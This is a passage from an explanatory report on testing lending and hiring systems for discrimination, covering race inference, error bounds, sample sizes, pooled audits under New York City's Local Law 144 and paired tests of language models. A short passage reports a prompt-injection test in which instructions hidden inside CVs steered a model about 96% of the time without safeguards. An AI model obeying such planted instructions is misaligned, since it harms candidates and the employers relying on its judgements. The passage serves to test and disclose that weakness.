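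Recent work has extended BISG to more people without making it much more accurate. About 10% of the population have surnames that do not appear in the census table, so standard BISG uses the national average for them. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) instead uses a model that predicts race from the surname itself. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the census table with lists of names written by a language model and reports accuracy comparable to standard BISG in Florida and North Carolina. Adding first names improves accuracy further. The generated lists could help where no official table of surnames exists, though a tester would first have to check the predictions against local people whose race is known.

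### Third parties, encryption and invented applicants

A lender may be able to obtain or infer the protected attribute but not want the same staff to see it together with each customer's name. One solution is to involve an outside organisation. Osoba's team describes how Airbnb uses an outside facilitator and another company's estimates of Airbnb users' race, and how Meta combines BISG with outside facilitators to study who sees its advertisements.

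LinkedIn keeps the work inside the company but splits it between two teams. The testing team holds the race probabilities and the product team holds the outcomes. The calculation has four steps:

1. Both teams encrypt the members' identifiers, each with its own key. The order of encryption makes no difference, so the teams can match their records without reading the identifiers.
2. The product team encrypts the outcomes and sends them to the testing team.
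3. For each racial group, the testing team multiplies every encrypted outcome by that member's probability of belonging to the group, and adds up the results. The encryption allows this arithmetic without revealing any outcome. The team also adds up the probabilities, then multiplies both totals by the same secret random number.
4. The product team decrypts the two totals and divides one by the other. The random number cancels, which leaves the group's average outcome.

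LinkedIn also randomly changes some survey answers before using them. With six racial categories, it keeps a true answer with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 5), where ε is a privacy setting. At ε = 3, it keeps about 80% of answers and changes the rest, so nobody can be sure what any one member said. LinkedIn has used the system on two of its ranking products, which shows that the method is practical at scale. But encryption hides errors in the race probabilities without reducing them, and Osoba and colleagues leave the task of adjusting BISG to fit LinkedIn's own members for future work.

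Synthetic data avoids the privacy problem, because the tester invents the applicants and chooses their groups. Ramadan and colleagues mention Themis, a tool that generates test inputs from a description of what the software accepts. But the tester has to invent the applicants' incomes too. If a tester gave groups A and B the same range of incomes, the income rule that passed 80% of one real group and 50% of the other would appear to treat them equally.

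### How labelling errors hide or exaggerate a gap

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for loans, and the system approves 600 in group A and 400 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.67. The tester has to infer each person's group, using a method that mislabels 25% of each group at random.

The people labelled A are then 750 members of group A, of whom 450 were approved, and 250 members of group B, of whom 100 were approved, so their approval rate is 55%. The same calculation for the people labelled B gives 45%. The impact ratio appears to be 0.82, and a system that should fail the four-fifths rule passes it.

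With groups of equal size and an error rate of e, random errors multiply the gap by 1 − 2e, which is 0.5 here. A tester who knew that the errors were random could double the measured 10 points to recover the true gap. The North Carolina labels were more accurate than this, but they could still mislead a tester. If the true approval rates were 45% for Black applicants and 60% for everyone else, labels with their pattern of errors would change the ratio from 0.75 to 0.84, again assuming that the errors were unrelated to approval.

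*STRATA* notes that BISG often labels members of minorities as white if they live in affluent areas. These people are probably more likely than average to get a loan, so counting them as white lowers the minority group's measured approval rate and exaggerates the gap between the groups.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, analyse this with simple examples. In a city with two neighbourhoods, the north has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the south has the reverse. The tester knows only where each applicant lives. She can label everyone in the north A and everyone in the south B, or she can weight each northerner as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. The first two rows below are their examples, and the third is a case with random errors.

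| Lender's decisions | True gap (A minus B) | Gap from labels | Gap from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| Approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the north, 20% of A and 30% of B in the south | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Approves 60% of A and 20% of B in both areas | 40 | 16 | 6 |

In the first row, all 30 members of group B in the north get loans, but the labels count their approvals under group A. Weights give the right answer there because neighbours from different groups have the same chance of approval. When those chances differ, weights also give a wrong answer. They exaggerate the gap if group B is approved more often than its neighbours and understate it if group B is approved less often. LinkedIn's method uses weights, so these errors can affect it.

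Chen and Kallus's team confirmed the pattern on about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded race. When the researchers inferred race from location alone, labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weights understated them. Raising the certainty required for a label from 50% to 90% made the overstatement larger and increased the share of people left without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

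Car insurance gives a similar result with names included. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to average monthly premiums for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. Using self-reported race, the premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters. If the labels had mixed the groups at random, the measured difference would have fallen to $1.71, but the inferred labels gave $3.42. For Asian voters, the inferred labels understated the difference, giving $1.77 instead of $2.04, so a tester could not have applied the same correction to both groups.

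### Putting limits on the true gap

A tester can calculate the full range of gaps that the data allow instead of a single estimate. In the third row of the table, the lender approves 48 of the 100 applicants in the north, where 70 belong to group A. At least 18 of those approved must be from group A, because group B has only 30 applicants there, and all 48 could be. In the south, where 32 of 100 applicants get loans, the same reasoning gives between 0 and 30 from group A. Across the city, group A's approval rate could be anywhere from 18% to 78%, and the gap could range from 44 points in favour of group B to 76 points in favour of group A.

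Kallus and colleagues proved that no tighter limits are possible without further assumptions. The upper and lower limits are equal only if the clues perfectly predict either the group or the decision. In the first row of the table, for example, the neighbourhood determines every decision, so the gap must be 40 points. In other cases, more applications of the same kind won't make the limits equal, because the tester never sees a person's group and decision together.

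The researchers tried the method on mortgage applications, using county, income or both as clues. The limits always contained the true gap, but they were wide and never ruled out a gap of zero. Surnames might have narrowed the limits, but the public data did not include them. Better clues did help in a test of a formula for choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Using genetic data to infer race, the researchers could tell that, among patients who needed a high dose, the formula identified Asian patients less often than others.

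For a fairness requirement, the tester can calculate the limits of the impact ratio in the same way. If the requirement is a ratio of at least 0.8, a system passes when both limits are above 0.8 and fails when both are below it. If 0.8 lies between the limits, the result is inconclusive, which a lender would probably see often.

Stronger assumptions allow a narrower estimate of disparity. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduces BIRDiE, a method that assumes surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded details. Under that assumption, differences in approval rates between surnames can be used to estimate differences between races. The assumption would fail if, say, Asian applicants with Indian and Vietnamese surnames had different approval rates for reasons the data did not capture.

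In lending, location is more likely to cause bias. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers inferring race from surnames alone, which avoids that bias but makes the estimate less precise. Surnames can also mislead, because a woman who took her husband's name has a surname that carries information about his race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that the resulting bias depends on how often women take the surname of a husband of another race, how much the surname misleads the method, and how far these women's outcomes differ from those of other women of their race. All three factors could affect a lender's comparison of approval rates for women.

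Fully checking any of these assumptions requires data on some people whose race and loan decision are both known. A lender that can lawfully ask people their race would learn more from a few thousand answers than from millions of inferred labels, if it chose the people at random and most of them replied.

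## Comparing outcomes between groups

A lender that knows or can estimate each applicant's group can test its system by comparing its past decisions across groups. The arithmetic is simple, but testers can easily draw the wrong conclusion, especially when they have few applicants or combine decisions that should be analyzed separately.

### From decisions to a result

The test has five steps:

1. Choose the outcome that matters to the applicant. Approval is the obvious one, but a lender could approve equal shares of two groups and charge one of them more interest. The tester also has to decide how to count people who gave up halfway, for instance when the officer asked for more documents.
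2. Collect the final decisions for a fixed period from the notices. If someone applied three times, the tester has to decide whether to count her once or three times.
3. Split the decisions by group, and record how many applicants have no known group.
4. Compute the impact ratio, or whichever metric the requirement names, and its uncertainty.
5. Compare the result with the threshold.

Software teams can automate most of this. *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool built at IBM that uses a set of people as each test case for group fairness. The case fails if the impact ratio falls outside a chosen range, by default 0.8 to 1.25. The upper limit is 1 ÷ 0.8, so the result doesn't depend on which group is in the numerator. The tool sends invented applicants directly to the model, so in the loan system it would miss the effects of the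 income rule and the loan officer.

### How much a small sample can show

In one quarter, a lender approves 80 of 200 applicants in group A and 15 of 50 in group B. The approval rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.75. If the requirement is a ratio of at least 0.8 in each quarter, the system has failed. But one more approval in group B would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8, so the failure may reflect who happened to apply that quarter rather than the system.

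A 95% confidence interval helps to answer this. It is a range of long-run ratios compatible with the counts, and the method gives a range that contains the true ratio about 95 times in 100. Statisticians usually calculate it from the natural logarithm of the ratio, which varies more evenly around its true value than the ratio does. The standard error, which measures how much the logarithm varies by chance, is

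√(1/15 − 1/50 + 1/80 − 1/200) = 0.233

The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −0.744 and 0.168, which convert back to ratios of 0.48 and 1.18. The data are consistent with the system approving group B anywhere from about half as often as group A to somewhat more often.

With so few applicants, a fair system would often fail. If the lender approved 38% of both groups in the long run, the lower rate would be less than 0.8 times the higher in about 27% of quarters. If the true rates were instead 40% and 30%, a standard significance test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the tester would need about 900 applicants in group A and 225 in group B.

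Showing that the ratio of the two approval rates is below 0.8 takes far more data than showing that the rates differ. In the table, the approval rates stay at 40% and 30%, and only the number of applicants changes.

| Applicants in A and B | 95% interval for the ratio | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 50 | 0.48 to 1.18 | Very little |
| 2,000 and 500 | 0.65 to 0.87 | The rates differ, but the true ratio could be above 0.8 |
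| 20,000 and 5,000 | 0.72 to 0.79 | The true ratio is below 0.8 |

A requirement therefore has to state what happens when the interval includes the threshold. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows US employment guidance and counts a difference as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap between the two rates is at least 1.96 times its standard error. In the first row the gap is 1.3 standard errors, so it would not count as adverse impact. In the second row the gap is 4.1 standard errors, so it would count, even though the true ratio could be 0.87.

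This standard gives the company the benefit of the doubt. The opposite standard would pass a system only if the whole interval were above 0.8, which a small lender could rarely achieve. Even if it approved exactly 40% of each group, with 200 applicants in one and 50 in the other, the interval would run from 0.68 to 1.46. It seems better to allow a third result, "inconclusive", and to require the lender to keep adding quarters of data until the interval is narrow enough. Combining quarters works only while the system stays much the same.

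### Testing scores instead of decisions

Some testers compare the model's scores instead of its decisions because scores are easier to obtain. A common method is to find the median score of all applicants and compare the share of each group above it. In the earlier example of two groups with the same average score, half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. But a threshold of 70 approves 30% of group A and 10% of group B, so the ratio for decisions is 0.33.

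With language models, the form of the answer also matters. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four language models 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for judgements in six forms, including a score, a pass or fail, and a choice between two candidates. The scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than the pass-or-fail answers did, and the order of the CVs affected the choice between two candidates. An employer that relies on a model's pass-or-fail answers would therefore learn little from testing the model's scores.

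### Smaller groups and repeated tests

Samples are even smaller when a tester compares intersections of attributes, such as women in group B. If group B's 50 applicants were 25 women and 25 men, and six of the women and nine of the men got loans, the ratio of the women's loan rate to group A's would be 0.6. This is lower than the 0.75 for group B as a whole, but the interval is wider, from 0.29 to 1.23.

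Comparing every group with the most-approved group is also a problem, because that group's high rate is often partly due to luck. Two sexes and seven ethnic categories make 14 groups. If each had 50 applicants and the same long-run approval rate of 40%, the highest rate would typically be about 52%. An average group would then have a ratio of about 0.77 and appear to fail the four-fifths rule. A tester can reduce this problem by choosing a comparison group in advance, such as the largest one.

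Running many tests also produces false alarms. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of flagged results on average. The tester ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance), then compares each p-value with a limit that starts strict and loosens with rank.

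With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.30, four are below the usual 0.05, but the tester flags only the first two because only they are within their own limits. The other two gaps may be real, in which case the correction has made the tester miss them. A lender that uses the tests to decide which files to read could reasonably skip the correction, while one that has to report violations should probably apply it.

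### How pooling hides a gap

Combining decisions from different jobs, branches or loan types gives a larger sample, but it can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. In the example below, 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1 |

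Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the groups' pooled selection rates are equal. The second employer's preference for group A does not help members of group A who wanted the first job.

Pooling data across jobs can also create a gap between groups even when each job has the same selection rate for both. Suppose 60% of applicants from each group are selected for one job and 20% for another. If 80 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B, a ratio of 0.54.

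A tester with small samples can instead measure the gap within each job and average the results. This avoids the false alarm in the second example, and it can reveal a modest gap that favors the same group in many jobs. The average would still miss the gaps in the first example, because +20 and −20 points average to zero. The tester therefore also needs to examine the results for each job separately, however uncertain they are.

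### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, found this kind of masking in real hiring data. Pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers, provided the records under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the results. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

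The applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, and about 58% of applications received one.

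About 40% of applicants had stated their race. Across all positions combined, pymetrics had recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, which passes the four-fifths rule and agrees with the company's earlier analysis. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

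| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 136 | 75 |
| Positions with adverse impact, after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
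| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last four rows use the corrected count. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions, but in the paper it is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to them. Many of those applications still received a recommendation. The share of applications is much larger than the share of positions partly because a position with many applicants provides enough data to confirm a gap.

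Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the gaps. The grouped ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Sex alone made little difference, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. But 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their own combination of race and sex. Part of this increase probably comes from the comparison group. Black women had a slightly higher recommendation rate than Black applicants overall but a lower average ratio (0.80 compared with 0.84), because the researchers compared them with the group that had the highest recommendation rate among a larger number of small groups.

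These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had also found that seven of its models were constrained to avoid adverse impact. In an interview with Smith (2026, *Q&A*), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also suspected that the employees used for training were not very diverse, but stressed that the study has no causal evidence. The people who applied for a job may also have differed from those on whom pymetrics had checked the model.

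The study measures only the model's recommendation, because the researchers did not know whom the employers hired. They argue that a person without a recommendation was very likely to be rejected, which is plausible when positions attract 2,400 applications on average. They also could not judge whether the recommended applicants were better suited to the jobs, or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well.

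Because data on race are missing, the study probably missed some affected positions, as the researchers say, but the measured gaps could also be distorted if the people who answered were not representative. Many applicants lived in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force. The results cover only one vendor's games up to 2022, so they are weak evidence about software that reads CVs today.

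The clearest objection to the pooled analysis is that employment law requires each job to be analysed separately. At least some employers accept this. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, told its members that US law already requires analysis by position. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reported that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. According to Marketplace's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*, its reporters could not reach the company either. The US hiring guidelines may soon be withdrawn, but pooling would hide the same gaps under any other threshold.

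Comparing groups also misses harm to individuals whom many employers reject. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. Both rates were higher than independent decisions would have produced. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found no more applicants rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would produce.

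The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. At least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. But in a simulation where people applied to a realistic range of jobs, they had to apply for 25 before the chance of being rejected for all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

### New York City's compulsory audits

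New York City has required a version of the group outcome test since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. This measure can miss gaps at the employer's cut-off. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

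The published audits of pymetrics show how much the results depend on the details of the testing. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) reviews tests that pymetrics ran on its own 2022 data, pooled across jobs. It reports ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and an overall "pass". Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own worked example also appears to merge data from different employers, so the company may well have done what the city asked.

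The calculation left out 200,486 applicants whose sex and race were unknown, and leaving people out can change the result. If a tool selects 50 of 100 people known to be in group A and 45 of 100 known to be in group B, the ratio is 0.9. If another 50 members of group B did not state their group, and the tool selected 12 of them, the true ratio is 0.76. When Gerchick's team allowed for missing data, they found that many audited tools could be in breach of the four-fifths rule. An employer can report the number of unknowns, as pymetrics did, but readers cannot tell from that number whether the ratio is too high or too low.

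The treatment of small groups also affected the result. BABL AI's criteria allow an auditor to omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the total. The 729 Native American women in the audit had the highest selection rate, 66.7%, but fell below that limit. The auditor therefore compared the other groups with white women, whose rate was 59.8%, and the lowest ratio was 0.87, which meets the four-fifths rule. Asian women, Asian men and Black men would all have had ratios just under 0.8, and so failed the rule, if they had been compared with the Native American women. That comparison is not necessarily fairer, since small groups often have extreme rates.

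Some of the audit's figures are also hard to reconcile. The audit gives selection rates of 57.4% for white men and 59.8% for white women, but only 55.4% for all white applicants. If all three are right, the tool must have rejected nearly all of the roughly 8,300 white applicants missing from the breakdown by sex. The figures for Black and Asian applicants have the same problem, so a counting error seems more likely.

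pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a guide to a July 2025 audit of data from 2024, again reports pooled figures, this time with Black applicants selected most often. The guide presents the audit as ensuring that the company's tools are "fair and unbiased", whereas the audit itself states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free". An applicant who reads only the guide would get a much stronger assurance than the auditor gave.

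Few employers publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had audits among them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after this problem.

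The audits that employers do publish probably give too favourable a picture. In the 13 reports collected for *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The researchers cited by Consumer Reports suspect that employers withhold unfavourable results because a published ratio of 0.6 could invite a lawsuit, and a company's lawyers may consider it safer to break the audit law than to publish.

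Enforcement has done little to change that calculation. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. It also reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. That is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants seldom see how the software scored them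 or treated other people.

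## Changing a protected attribute and comparing the results

A paired test is meant to check whether a particular applicant would have had a different answer as a member of another group. Comparing a lender's approval rates, such as 40% for one group and 30% for another, can't show this. The tester submits two applications that differ only in a protected attribute, or in something that signals it, such as a first name, and compares the final decisions. If the system approves James and refuses Anna, who has the same job, income and credit history, the test fails.

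The tester doesn't need to know whether James or Anna should get the loan, because the test only requires the two answers to match. Software engineers call this a metamorphic test. It checks whether the output responds as expected to a change in the input, without checking either output against a correct answer. For example, a tester can double the amount entered in a currency converter and see whether the result doubles. However, a loan system that refused everybody, or judged James and Anna equally badly, would also pass.

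### From job applications to loan applications

Economists used paired tests on employers long before anyone used them on software. In a correspondence audit, researchers send invented applications to real employers and compare the reply rates. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which CVs with distinctively white-sounding names received substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical CVs with Black-sounding names. The invented applications that Bommasani's team reanalysed came from a later correspondence audit.

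An employer that received the same CV twice under different names would become suspicious, so economists also vary other details and compare averages over many applications. Most software processes each application independently, so a tester can submit copies that differ only in the protected attribute and learn something from a single pair.

The loan system is harder to test this way than a model alone. Its form does not ask about ethnicity, so the tester has to change the applicant's name instead. The scoring model never receives the name, so a name test of the model alone would always pass. In the full system, the name reaches the credit data company and the loan officer. The company has no file on an invented person, and if the tester changed a real applicant's name, the company might return the wrong file or none. The tester could replace the company's feed with a stand-in that returns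 the same file for both applications, but the test would then not detect whether the real feed matches some groups' names less reliably.

The loan officer might also notice a duplicate. The tester could send the two versions to different officers at random, but one officer may be stricter than the other, so a single pair would no longer prove anything. When people are part of the system, the tester has to average over many pairs, as the economists do.

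### Themis

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination*, automated the paired test in Themis, the test generator mentioned earlier. The user lists the input fields and their allowed values, and Themis does the rest:

1. It invents an applicant at random and records the decision.
2. It reruns the application with the other values of the protected attribute.
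3. If any rerun changes the decision, it counts the applicant as a flip.
4. It repeats this with new applicants until the share of flips is precise enough.

The causal discrimination score is the share of possible applicants who would get a different decision if only a protected attribute were changed. For example, a score of 13% for race means that changing only race would change the decision for 13% of possible applicants.

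The causal discrimination score can reveal opposite gaps that cancel out in pooled approval rates. UMass Amherst's *Software Fairness* (2023), a set of lecture slides, describes a hypothetical program that lends to every green applicant and no purple ones in Europe, and does the reverse in Asia. With equal numbers of applicants in each region, green and purple applicants have the same pooled approval rate, but the score is 100%.

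Themis can also search for every combination of attributes whose score exceeds a threshold. If changing sex alone flips 20% of decisions, then allowing both sex and age to change must flip at least 20%, because all the original flips are still possible. So if sex alone exceeds the threshold, Themis skips every larger combination that includes it. This pruning cut the number of causal tests by a factor of 148 on average, though a few very large reductions raised that average. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extremes, was 26.

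Galhotra et al. tested 20 decision programs trained on public census or credit data, 12 of which used published methods for avoiding discrimination. One decision tree, designed to avoid discrimination by sex, gave favourable predictions to men and women at rates about half a percentage point apart. But changing the person's sex flipped 11.3% of its predictions, and changing race flipped 38.4%.

In the paper's most dramatic result, changing country of birth and race together flipped 98.1% of one program's predictions. The abstract presents this as a failure of methods for removing discrimination, but the results table lists it under a standard model that used no such method. The test also counts an applicant as flipped if any of the many combinations of country and race changes the prediction, so attributes with more values tend to produce higher percentages.

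### Aequitas

Testing random applicants is an inefficient way to find flips if the flips are rare and close together. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents Aequitas, a tool that searches for them more directly. (A fairness toolkit released that year has the same name.) Aequitas relies on the fact that most models' outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly. If changing an applicant's sex flips the decision, it will probably do so for someone with a slightly different income too.

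Aequitas starts with a random search. If 1% of possible applicants would flip, testing 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Aequitas then searches around each flip by repeatedly raising or lowering one unprotected field by one step and running the paired test. The simplest version chooses the field and direction at random. A second version learns which direction produces more flips, and a third also learns which fields to change.

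In tests on six income-prediction models, up to 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated were discriminatory. This figure does not estimate how often real people would be affected, because Aequitas concentrates its search around flips it has already found. To estimate how common flips are, a tester needs to use the random search.

Udeshi and colleagues also used the flips to repair the models. They added a batch of flips to the training data, retrained the model, and repeated this as long as the estimated share of flips kept falling. The largest reduction was 94%, in a decision tree. Because the invented applicants had no recorded outcomes to learn from, they suggest assigning outcomes by majority vote among several models, which could pass on a bias that those models share.

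Research on fairness testing grew quickly after these tools appeared. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, which covers papers up to 2023, 89% of the papers date from 2019 or later. Most of this research, including the work on Themis and Aequitas, concentrated on models. Both tools can test any program that turns a set of fields into a decision, but the 26 programs in their evaluations were all trained models, without data feeds, business rules or staff.

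### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 random pairs and finds no flips. If the true flip rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when f is about 0.3%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below 0.3%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of pairs. To lower it to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 pairs without a flip.

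Even 0.3% could be a lot of people. For a lender with 200,000 applicants a year, it would be 600.

Themis handles this case badly. It stops when the margin of error is small enough, using the formula

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/r)

where p is the share of flips so far, r is the number of applicants tested and z depends on the confidence level. If p is zero, the margin is zero too, so once Themis had tested its minimum number of applicants it would stop and report no uncertainty at all. A tester who finds no flips should report the 3/r limit instead.

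The limit applies only to the kind of applicants the tester generated. If the tester draws incomes evenly from zero to a million, most applicants will be far from the approval threshold, and hardly any decisions will flip. Real applicants may be clustered around the threshold, where more decisions could flip. The pairs also have to be independent. A tester who puts 100 pairs of names on each of ten applications has 1,000 pairs, but has learned little about how the system treats any other application.

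### Separating flips from random variation

Some systems give different answers to the same question. Language models often do, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make them always choose the most likely next word. If a model approves a borderline applicant 90% of the time, 18% of pairs of identical applications will get different answers (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If a tester changes the name in one application of each pair and 18% of the pairs get different answers, the result is not evidence that the name affected the decision.

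To separate the effect of the change from random variation, the tester can submit each application at least twice unchanged. The tester then compares how often the decision differs between identical copies with how often it differs between an original and its altered copy. If 18% of identical pairs and 26% of altered pairs receive different decisions, the change had an effect. With enough repeats, the tester can also estimate each version's chance of approval, which is the quantity to compare when testing individual fairness.

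The direction of the flips is informative too. Suppose 40 of 1,000 pairs get different decisions, and the man gets the loan in 30 of them. If the flips were due only to random variation, they would favour men and women about equally, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. But looking only at direction would miss a system that favoured men for some loans and women for others, so both the number of flips and their direction are worth checking.

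### Hiring software in 2026

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested the kind of software that ranks job applicants. For each of five jobs, language models wrote CVs for 100 invented candidates. They wrote each CV first without personal details, then in nine versions that signalled different combinations of sex, origin, age, language, disability and distance from work. The ranking software summarised each CV and scored how closely it matched the job description.

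Some of the candidates were deliberately unqualified. Without them, the audit could miss software that promoted everybody with a particular background, qualified or not.

The audit counted a flip when a candidate entered or left a top ten. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates flipped, depending on the version, and all nine versions passed the audit's 5% limit. But the top tens held only 50 of the 500 candidates, so a 3.2% flip rate means that eight of those 50, or 16%, lost their places to eight others. Under the 5% limit, 12 could have lost their places.

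The test could also miss a penalty applied equally to all women, because it ranked each version only against other CVs of the same version. Women competed only with women, so if the software had taken the same number of points off every woman's CV, the order would have stayed the same and nobody would have flipped. The average scores rule out a large penalty of this kind, since they rose slightly in all nine versions. But the study had no second neutral version of each CV, so it cannot show how much of the movement came from rewriting the text alone.

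In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) used paired tests to find individual decisions that deserved review. Barach trained a simple model on census data to stand in for hiring software, and treated an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the candidate. For each of 14,653 people, Barach then set sex, race and age group to the values chosen to represent the privileged group, and scored the person again.

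The decision changed for 8.0% of people. Only 0.9% of people had been rejected and would otherwise have advanced. The other 7.1% had advanced and would otherwise have been rejected, and they made up more than half of everyone who advanced. Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score would find 55% of the wrongly rejected candidates. This is a strange measure of success, because the paired test has already identified all of them and a reviewer could review that 0.9% directly.

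In the November 2026 audit of language models for hiring, Roy and colleagues added names to their CVs. With Indian surnames, they found no significant difference in scores between disadvantaged castes and other groups. They also reported some large individual differences, but they picked these out afterwards from a large number of scores, where a few such differences would be likely even without any bias. For example, one model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same CV, after giving both 85 for a stronger version.

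They also tested 400 first names associated with five racial or ethnic groups in the US. Three of the models showed no significant differences, but the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29. For one surgeon's CV, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. The introduction's summary, "little or no bias in any of the LLMs we tested", understates the differences in Nemotron's scores.

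The same method works for anything that should not affect a decision. Roy's team hid instructions to the model inside CVs. The instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without safeguards and less than 6% of the time with the best safeguards.

### When the model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran the largest of these experiments, sending 40,726 requests to five language models. They put each of 40 names on the same 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency medical cases. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four.

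None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the approval rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points against Black applicants to 0.2 in their favour. Black names were rated slightly higher, by about 0.05 points.

To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers added artificial gaps to some of the rankings. The method measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, though the smaller result was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large effects but weaker evidence against small ones.

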